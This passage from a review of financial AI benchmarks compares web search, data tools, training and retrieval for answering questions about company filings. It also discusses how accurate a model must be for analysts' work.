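Hu and colleagues also compared DeepSeek-R1 on its own website with the same model on a platform that has a financial data plug-in. The plug-in version scored 69.2% instead of 37.3% on current data and 40.3% instead of 35.2% on simple look-ups, but it did no better on complex questions (13.9% and 14.0%).

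### Web search and structured data

The strongest results for data tools come from Daloopa, which sells one. Kim and Huang, who work there, gave agents 500 questions that each ask for a single figure. Some agents could only search the web, while others could also query Daloopa's database. To use the database, an agent looks up the company, finds the name of the metric it needs, and requests the value for a period. These are the results with reasoning switched on:

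| Model | Web search only | With Daloopa's data tool | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 19.8% | 90.8% | 71.0 points |
| GPT-5.2 | 70.8% | 89.2% | 18.4 points |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 69.2% | 90.6% | 21.4 points |

Claude's 71-point difference is a poor guide to the value of structured data, and the differences for GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro are more informative. Claude's web tool returned only short extracts from search results, while the other two models could open whole pages and PDFs. Claude also often found relevant information but didn't commit to an answer. Kim and Huang estimate that this failure to commit accounts for about 35 of the 71 points.

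Even those probably overstate the benefit for an analyst. The questions and gold answers came from the database that the tool searches, so the answer was always there. An analyst might ask about a figure that Daloopa doesn't cover, or an explanation in the text of a 10-K.

Daloopa had reported a similar result in an earlier test, which asked chatbots 500 questions through their ordinary web apps. Claude Opus 4.1 scored 91.6% with the data tool and 31.4% without it, while ChatGPT scored 64.2% using web search. Answers had to match exactly, which favours a tool that returns the stored number.

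#### Fiscal years

In the earlier test, 170 questions were about companies whose fiscal year differs from the calendar year. Claude with the data tool answered 88.2% of them correctly, and ChatGPT, the best of the chatbots without it, answered 42.4%. (Daloopa's conclusion gives slightly different figures, 87.7% and 43.3%.) Based on the overall scores, ChatGPT must have answered about 75% of the other 330 questions correctly, and Claude with the tool about 93%. ChatGPT therefore scored about 33 points lower on the companies with unusual fiscal years, while Claude with the tool scored only about 5 points lower.

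Some of these questions may have had two defensible answers. One asked for the overseas building orders of Hazama Ando, a Japanese construction company, at the end of fiscal 2022. Daloopa's answer was ¥10,969 million. Grok answered ¥14,569 million and attributed it to the year that ended in March 2023, which Japanese companies usually call fiscal 2022. Daloopa treated that as the fiscal 2023 figure.

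The data tool has problems with fiscal years too. In Kim and Huang's newer test, accuracy with the tool was about 96% for companies whose fiscal year ends in December, 78.6% for September and 64.7% for March. The March figure is based on only 17 questions, so its 95% interval runs from 41% to 83%.

The database names a fiscal year after the calendar year in which it starts, so the year from April 2022 to March 2023 is "2022FY". The tool's instructions didn't explain this, and agents often assumed the name came from the year in which the fiscal year ends, so they requested "2023FY". Confusion about periods, including this mistake, caused 29 of the 46 errors by Claude Opus 4.5, the best-performing agent. Better instructions would probably prevent many of these errors.

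### How much the tools matter

Zhang and colleagues conclude from FrontierFinance, their set of 220 investment research questions, that the harness affects performance more than the model does. They tested three models, first with only the models' built-in web search and then with the harness from version 2 of the Finance Agent Benchmark. That harness has six tools, including EDGAR search, market prices and a calculator. Scores are the average share of grading criteria met.

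| Model | Web search only | Finance harness |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 33.0% | 45.0% |
| GPT 5.5 | 20.7% | 43.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 30.7% | 30.5% |

The finance harness more than doubled GPT 5.5's score but did not improve Gemini 3.1 Pro's. It also raised GPT 5.5's cost from $0.55 to $2.80 per question, so some of the gain may come from doing more work rather than from having better tools. With the same finance harness, nine models scored between 30.5% and 49.2%. That range is about as wide as the largest gain from the tools, so the evidence supports only the conclusion that a score reflects the model and tools together.

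The highest score, 56.0%, came from a system built by Samaya AI, the company that made the benchmark. The system has its own models, data index and tools, so the result can't show which of them helped. The disputed answer keys are another reason not to rely on small score differences on this test.

The agents also used their memory to decide where to look. Of the web pages that Claude Fable 5 tried to open, 26.7% were on sites that none of its earlier searches had returned, such as the SEC's. Going directly to a site can save a search, but these attempts failed more often than those that followed a search result, partly because the model had invented some of the addresses.

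### Finding the inputs and calculating from them

Wang and colleagues designed BigFinanceBench to show which part of the work models get wrong. They gave ten models web search, EDGAR search, a page reader and a tool for running calculations. On the benchmark's 928 questions, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 both earned 58.8% of the rubric points, and GPT-5.5 had the highest share of correct final answers, at 44.3%. The benchmark comes from Rogo, a company with its own financial research agent. To make the benchmark hard, Rogo included only questions that this agent and at least one other leading system had failed. The 44.3% therefore doesn't estimate how often GPT-5.5 would answer an analyst's ordinary questions correctly.

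One question asks whether the adjusted operating profit of Dayforce, a payroll software company, would be overstated if spending on developing its own software counted as a real cost. The calculation is a single subtraction:

$410.5 million − $90.1 million = $320.4 million

The harder part is checking that management's $410.5 million doesn't already include a charge for that software. If it did, the subtraction would count some of the cost twice.

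The researchers sorted the grading criteria into retrieval (finding a figure), definition (choosing a formula or assumption) and calculation. Scores were lowest for calculation, but an agent that starts with a wrong figure usually loses the calculation points as well. The researchers therefore looked separately at attempts with full marks for retrieval and definition, where nine of the ten models earned between 84.1% and 87.6% of the calculation points. The models differed much more in how often they got the inputs right.

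Stronger agents therefore seem to differ from weaker ones mainly in how well they find and define the inputs. Calculation still matters, since even with the right inputs the nine models lost 12–16% of the calculation points. Questions with inputs that are easy to find may also have easier calculations. The models still differed only slightly in calculation when compared on the same questions, but this comparison can't show how well they would have calculated on questions where they never found the inputs.

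*FinFIRST* seems to show the opposite, because the 15 model configurations it tested did worse at calculating and writing the answer than at finding the raw data. The two results may be compatible, since BigFinanceBench's calculation score would also look low if it included attempts with wrong inputs. *FinDeepIndicator* (2026) also scores the choice of formula, the data collection, the calculation and the final answer separately, which makes it possible to check whether wrong inputs explain a low calculation score.

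Some attempts in BigFinanceBench ended without a submitted answer. Gemini 3 Flash used up its 50 steps on 34% of attempts and Kimi K2.6 on 33%. Gemma 4 31B ended 83% of its attempts with a message that called no tool, which Wang and colleagues interpret as answering from memory. That can't easily explain why Gemma got 20.8% of the final answers right, since only 17% of its attempts ended any other way. In some of the 83%, the model had probably searched first and then written its answer as ordinary text instead of using the submission tool.

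### Correct calculations from wrong inputs

An agent that is given the documents may still choose the wrong figures from them. *DeepFinance* (Hahn, Shibata and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 21 tasks from private equity and investment banking, such as valuing a company or deciding how much to lend to it. Each task comes with a folder of about 19 files, including emails, spreadsheets and contracts, some of which conflict. A task would take a professional 27 hours on average. The best model, GPT-6 Astra, met 57.6% of the grading criteria, though its lead over the next three models was within the margin of error.

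Several of the models also appear on the Finance Agent leaderboard, where their scores are much closer together.

| Model | Finance Agent v2.1 | DeepFinance |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 60.4% | 57.6% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 67.9% | 54.8% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 61.8% | 54.3% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 67.7% | 41.4% |
| Inkling 2 Small | 67.5% | 29.8% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 65.4% | 27.3% |

Inkling 2 Small nearly matches Claude Opus 5.5 at researching public companies but scores 25 points lower on the longer tasks. The harnesses differ, and 21 tasks is a small sample, but a gap this large is unlikely to be chance. A firm that chose Inkling, the cheaper model, for its leaderboard score could find that it analyses a whole deal less well than expected.

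Hahn and colleagues report that models often calculated correctly from the wrong inputs. In a lending task, agents used the right method to work out how much a company could borrow but started from the wrong earnings subtotal. In a task about drug royalties, they applied the payment rules correctly to a sales forecast that left out a sales channel.

The benchmark's sample task shows how much such a mistake can cost. It involves valuing a company at 8.735 times its sustainable EBITDA of $7.520 million. The files also support a figure of $7.180 million for the past year's EBITDA, before adjustments for which customer contracts will last. An agent that used this figure would undervalue the company by

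(7.520 − 7.180) × 8.735 = $2.97 million

even if it did every later step correctly.

Agents also found important evidence but didn't use it. In one acquisition task, the buyer could choose the closing date, and a different date would have lowered the necessary offer by $1.25 million. Several agents noted the buyer's right to choose, but no frontier model found the saving in any attempt.

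## Does the gap show that financial work needs retrieval?

Many people take the closed-book gap as proof that financial work with language models needs retrieval. Spelled out, their argument has five premises:

1. Benchmark questions such as those in FinanceBench resemble analysts' real work.
2. Models that answer from memory are too inaccurate for that work.
3. These models lack information, not the ability to reason, since they do well in the oracle condition.
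4. Training cannot reliably supply the missing information.
5. Retrieval can.

The conclusion that financial work needs retrieval can mean just that a model needs the source text or data when it answers, or more broadly that it needs a program to search text for it, usually with a vector store. A firm that accepted only the first claim could paste each 10-K into the prompt instead of building a search system.

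### The questions resemble real work

FinanceBench may be too easy to represent an analyst's job. Mateega and colleagues note that it includes questions about the debt on a company's balance sheet, while an analyst would often count lease obligations as debt too. *Improving the Completeness and Comparability of Segment Disclosures* (2026) points out that real questions about 10-Ks also tend to need evidence from several places, and cites FinDER, a dataset built from analysts' real queries, as a realistic test.

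However, Islam and colleagues meant their questions to be a "minimum performance standard". A model that can't recall Boeing's costs can't combine them with figures from three other filings either, so results on easy questions probably overstate how well a model can work from memory. They also overstate how well search works, because several passages are harder to find than one. The objection therefore barely weakens the case against relying on memory, but it does weaken the case that retrieval solves the problem.

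### Memory is too inaccurate

GPT-4-Turbo's closed-book score of 9% partly reflects caution, since the model declined 131 of the 150 questions. To match its oracle score, it would have needed to answer 114 of those 131 correctly when pressed:

114 / 131 = 87%

The model got only 74% right on the questions it attempted, which were presumably the easier ones. Even if it had matched that rate on every question, about a quarter of its answers would have been wrong.

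Newer models are a more serious challenge to this premise. GPT-5.6-Sol gave acceptable earnings per share for large companies 87% of the time, though the tolerance was generous. Memory may soon be enough for a rough idea of a famous company's headline figures. But analysts also need figures for smaller companies and figures from the notes, and there is no comparable evidence for those.

### The missing ingredient is information

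On FinanceBench, GPT-4-Turbo failed 136 questions without documents and 22 with the right pages. Depending on how many questions it failed both times, the pages fixed between 114 and 128 of the 136 failures, or 84% to 94%. Most of the failures without documents were therefore due to missing information, but the 22 failures with the right pages had some other cause.

Reasoning matters more on harder questions. When Mateega and colleagues gave GPT-4o the relevant parts of Costco's 10-K, it correctly answered 44.7% of the basic questions and 2.2% of those that required an assumption. They then fine-tuned the model on 9,078 worked examples, many of them synthetic variations on questions their annotators had written. Its scores rose to 73.7% and 15.2%.

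The fine-tuning examples covered other problems and industries, so the model most likely improved by learning methods, such as averaging a balance over the year, rather than Costco's figures. The questions based on filings all concern one company, so the size of the gain may not carry over to others. Still, a model can lack the skill to use the right page even when it has it, and better search wouldn't fix that.

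### Training cannot supply the information

The strongest objection to this argument is that developers could train a model on the filings. Two groups have tried this with FinanceBench.

In *Learning Facts at Scale with Active Reading*, Lin, Berges and colleagues (2025) started with Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model. In their method, a model proposes ways to study each document, such as paraphrasing it or quizzing itself, and then uses them to write new training text. They generated about 4 billion words from the source documents. The table shows accuracy on FinanceBench.

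| Llama 3.1 8B | All questions | Information extraction only |
|---|---|---|
| Closed book, no extra training | 6.0% | 3.9% |
| Closed book, trained on the original text repeatedly | 10.5% | 18.4% |
| Closed book, trained with Active Reading | 26.8% | 66.2% |
| No extra training, relevant documents supplied | 44.4% | 84.7% |

Active Reading recovered (26.8 − 6.0) / (44.4 − 6.0) = 54% of the gap on all questions and 77% on information extraction. So the model learned many individual facts but did much worse when it also had to reason with them. The scores with documents are low by current standards because the model is small and had no training in following instructions.

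In *Synthetic Mixed Training*, Han, Kim and colleagues (2026) got closer. They trained two small models on a mixture of rewritten documents and model-written questions with explained answers. For comparison, they gave the same models without this training a search system that picked 128 chunks, reranked them and kept the best eight.

| Model | Trained, closed book | Untrained, with search | Trained, with search |
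|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 52.6% | 48.0% | 54.3% |
| Qwen3 8B | 55.5% | 58.8% | 60.2% |

Training scored higher than search for Llama but lower for Qwen. The differences were about seven and five questions out of 150, too few to show which method is better. Combining the two gave the highest score for both models, but again by only a few questions.

This is good evidence that training can match a basic search system when the model is small and the set of filings is fixed. It is much weaker evidence that training could replace retrieval in practice. GPT-5-mini answered 92% of the same 150 questions with search tools, and nobody has shown that a trained model can get near that score without documents. (The grading differed, but probably not by enough to explain a gap of more than 35 points.)

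#### More documents, less recall

The trained models also had only a small set of documents to learn. When Lin and colleagues ran a similar experiment with Wikipedia, adding 4 or 16 times as many articles made the model substantially worse at answering questions about the original ones. A higher learning rate (larger adjustments to the weights at each step) and a larger share of general text in the training mixture restored its performance.

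They then trained a model on all of Wikipedia, using 8 trillion tokens in total. It scored 23.5% on SimpleQA, a test of obscure facts, up from 7.3%. A model trained only on the relevant articles had scored 66% on the SimpleQA questions that have a Wikipedia source. The two sets of questions differ somewhat, but the contrast suggests that a model trained on every 10-K would recall each one less well than a model trained on a few hundred.

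Cost is a weaker reason to reject training than some writers suggest. *FinTradeBench* (2026) prefers retrieval partly because retrieval avoids "prohibitive retraining costs". Han and colleagues estimate that their most expensive run, including writing the training text, would take 18.5 hours on one H100, a common AI chip. The estimate assumes the chip always runs at full speed, which never happens, but most financial firms could afford a run several times as long. The cost would be much higher for a frontier model, or for a firm that retrained after every batch of new filings.

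#### Training on text is not the same as learning figures

Developers can also train a model on filings but leave out most of the numbers. *The Data Efficiency Frontier of Financial Foundation Models* (2025) describes a training set of 400 million tokens from 10-Ks, quarterly reports and proxy statements (documents for shareholder votes). The researchers kept only long passages of prose and discarded anything they couldn't convert cleanly, so the main financial statements were probably missing. They also looked for near-duplicate text. Removing near-duplicates is normally good practice, but it also removes repetition that helps a model learn a figure.

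The format matters too. In early tests, Han and colleagues found that leaving out details such as the company's name made the trained model less accurate. This makes sense, because the model can't use a cost figure properly without knowing which company it belongs to.

Outside finance, *Fine-Tuning vs. RAG for Multi-Hop Question Answering with Novel Knowledge* (Yang, Song and colleagues, 2026) compared fine-tuning with retrieval by testing three small models on events from 2024, after their training cutoffs. The multiple-choice questions had four options, so guessing would score 25%. On average, the models scored 29% with no help, 35% after training on the articles, 69% with retrieval and 84% after training on questions and answers.

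The 84% may overstate the benefit of training. One language model wrote the training questions and another wrote the test questions from the same passages, so some test questions may have closely resembled ones the models had already learned. Picking one of four options is also easier than producing a figure. The 35% is the better guide to what happens when a developer simply adds new documents to the training data.

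So training can supply small models with a good deal of the information in a known set of documents, but this is not yet nearly as reliable as giving a capable model the right page.

### Retrieval can supply it

Retrieval can also fail. *Transformer-Based Language Models Across Domain Verticals* (2026) describes it as shifting the reliability problem from the model to the search program, because a model given the wrong passage will quote it accurately. Such failures can be severe, as when GPT-4-Turbo scored only 19% with a shared vector store. But GPT-5-mini with search tools scored within three questions of its oracle score, so a good system can now do nearly as well on this test as one given the right pages.

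Putting the whole filing in the prompt is an alternative to text search. In Islam and colleagues' experiment, GPT-4-Turbo answered 79% of questions correctly this way, far more than with either kind of vector store. They recommend both vector stores and long context as ways of giving a model more information.

A structured database is another option. *Architecture Matters More Than Scale* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested Llama 3.1 8B with two kinds of store, one holding sentences and whole table rows from the report and the other holding single labelled values, such as "operating margin | 2020 = 12.5%". The labelled values worked better for the stand-alone questions in FinQA, while the sentences and table rows worked better for the conversations in ConvFinQA.

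Liu and colleagues call the labelled values "structured memory", but these are kept in a vector store, not in the model's weights. The system embeds the question and fetches the 12 most similar facts. Their experiment therefore compares two formats for the retrieved material, and provides little evidence about whether a model could do without it. Daloopa's data tool is a clearer alternative to text search.

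Long context, labelled facts and data tools all give the model source material when it answers. Their success supports the narrow conclusion that the model needs this material, but undermines the broad one that financial work needs retrieval. When a firm has thousands of filings, something still has to choose among them, but it doesn't have to be a vector store. An analyst who wants Boeing's costs for 2022 already knows the company and the year, and could select the right 10-K from a list.

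### Reasons that don't depend on the gap

If a future model could perfectly recall every filing in its training data, the closed-book gap on those filings would shrink to almost nothing and would no longer support the argument that financial work needs retrieval. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) lists other situations in which retrieval helps most, including fast-changing information, a need for citations and rules about which source counts as authoritative. All three are common in finance.

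New filings are the simplest case, because investors may want to act on a 10-K within minutes of its release. A firm could later retrain a model on the filing, but the news would be old by the time the new version was trained and tested.

Revised figures cause a related problem. A model with perfect recall might be able to give both operating losses that Boeing has reported for 2022, and even their order. But its training data couldn't show whether Boeing had revised the figure again after the training cutoff, and an analyst who needs the latest value has to rule that out. Someone testing an investment strategy on past data needs only the figure that investors had at the time. Both can get the right figure by choosing which document to use.

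Many documents are also private. Islam and colleagues left them out of FinanceBench because they are commercially sensitive, but note that analysts use them, especially in venture capital, where companies usually have no listed shares. A firm could train a model on its own deal files, but it would then have to make sure the model didn't reveal one client's figures to staff working for another. With a document store, the firm can control which files each user may open, and delete a file when a contract requires it.

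The last reason is traceability, the ability to show where a number came from. If a model answers "$63,078 million" from memory, a colleague who doubts the figure has no source to check. A model with perfect recall might add the correct page number, but the colleague would still need the filing to confirm it. So traceability requires that a person can get to the source, but not strictly that the model read it first. A system could answer from memory and then look for supporting evidence, though this seems roundabout, since it needs the same documents and most of the same search.

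A citation also has to be specific enough to expose a wrong column or unit. Nandula found that a genuine quotation may not be enough.

### How accurate is accurate enough?

Islam and colleagues consider a model that is right 79% of the time too unreliable to use with confidence in live financial work, and advise analysts to double-check its results against several sources. Mateega and colleagues argue that even 80% accuracy has minimal practical value, because a person must still verify every number, which often takes longer than doing the analysis from scratch.

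Whether they are right depends on how long a check takes. Suppose an analyst checks every answer, notices every error and then finds the correct figure by hand. If *p* is the model's accuracy, the average time per figure is

time to check + (1 − *p*) × time to find

If an analyst checks every answer and searches the filing only when the answer is wrong, the model saves time whenever a check takes less than *p* times as long as a search, where *p* is the model's accuracy. At 80% accuracy, a check must take less than 80% as long as a search. If finding a number in a 10-K takes five minutes and checking a cited one takes one minute, the average is 1 + 0.2 × 5 = 2 minutes, a saving of 60%. These times are illustrative, and a tired analyst won't notice every error.

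The opposing case is therefore strong for simple look-ups with precise citations, but much weaker for a figure such as adjusted EBITDA, where Mateega and colleagues found that models often missed one or two adjustments. Citations for the adjustments in the answer don't help the analyst find the ones the model left out. The analyst has to read most of the same pages again to find them, which takes about as long as the original work.

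#### When to stop checking

Mateega and colleagues also expect a model's usefulness to jump once professionals trust it enough to stop checking. Ignoring the time spent on corrections, skipping the check makes sense when

(1 − *p*) × cost of an undetected error < cost of a check

If a check takes one minute and an undetected error wastes ten hours of work, the model needs to be right more than 99.8% of the time before skipping the check saves time. If the error would waste only 20 minutes, 95% is enough. The threshold therefore depends on what the figure is for, and is much higher for a client's valuation than for an analyst's own notes.

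The more figures a report contains, the more likely it is to have an error. If each figure has an independent 99% chance of being right, a report with ten unchecked figures has a 90% chance of containing no errors, and a report with 100 has a 37% chance.

#### The 5% rule of thumb

Mateega and colleagues support the idea of a sharp threshold by pointing to materiality, the accounting concept for whether an error is large enough to matter to investors. They cite an SEC document for the principle that errors below 5% may be immaterial.

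That document, the SEC's *Staff Accounting Bulletin No. 99* (1999), mainly warns against relying on the 5% rule. The staff accept the rule as a first step, but write that exclusive reliance on any percentage "has no basis in the accounting literature or the law". The bulletin gives the staff's interpretation and is not a rule of the Commission. An error below 5% can be material if, for example, it turns a loss into a profit, hides a failure to meet analysts' expectations or affects whether a company complies with a loan agreement. If a company had revenue of $10,000 million and costs of $9,990 million, overstating its costs by $20 million, or about 0.2%, would turn a $10 million profit into a $10 million loss.

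Companies also don't treat every error above 5% of earnings as material. Acito, Burks and Johnson, in *The Materiality of Accounting Errors*, studied letters between companies and the SEC about accounting errors. In most of the cases they reviewed, managers judged an error immaterial although it exceeded 5% of earnings, often by a large amount. The SEC had asked about these cases, so they may not be typical.

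The 5% materiality rule can't justify a target of 95% accuracy, or any other accuracy target, because materiality concerns the size of an error, while a benchmark score measures how often a model makes one. A model that is right 95% of the time could be wrong by a factor of a thousand in the other 5% if it confuses thousands with millions.

#### What a regulator expects

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees U.S. brokerage firms, covers generative AI in its 2026 oversight report, which it presents as a resource for firms' compliance work. According to the law firm Goodwin (2026), the report describes robust testing for risks, including those to reliability and accuracy, and continued monitoring. Monitoring can include recording prompts and outputs, tracking model versions and having people validate the results. Another law firm's summary, Debevoise's *FINRA's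 2026 Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025), suggests testing before a firm starts using a model and again as the model or its uses change. These practices leave each firm to decide how accurate a model must be for a given task.

Some errors evidently get past firms' current checks. Randall (2026), in *Most finance firms have sent clients an AI-generated error*, reports a survey in which more than six in ten financial professionals believed that flawed AI content had reached clients. The headline is about firms, but the survey measured individuals' beliefs, and several respondents could have had the same incident in mind. Records of prompts and outputs would help a firm establish what a client received from a model, but someone would still have to check the filing to find out whether a figure was right.
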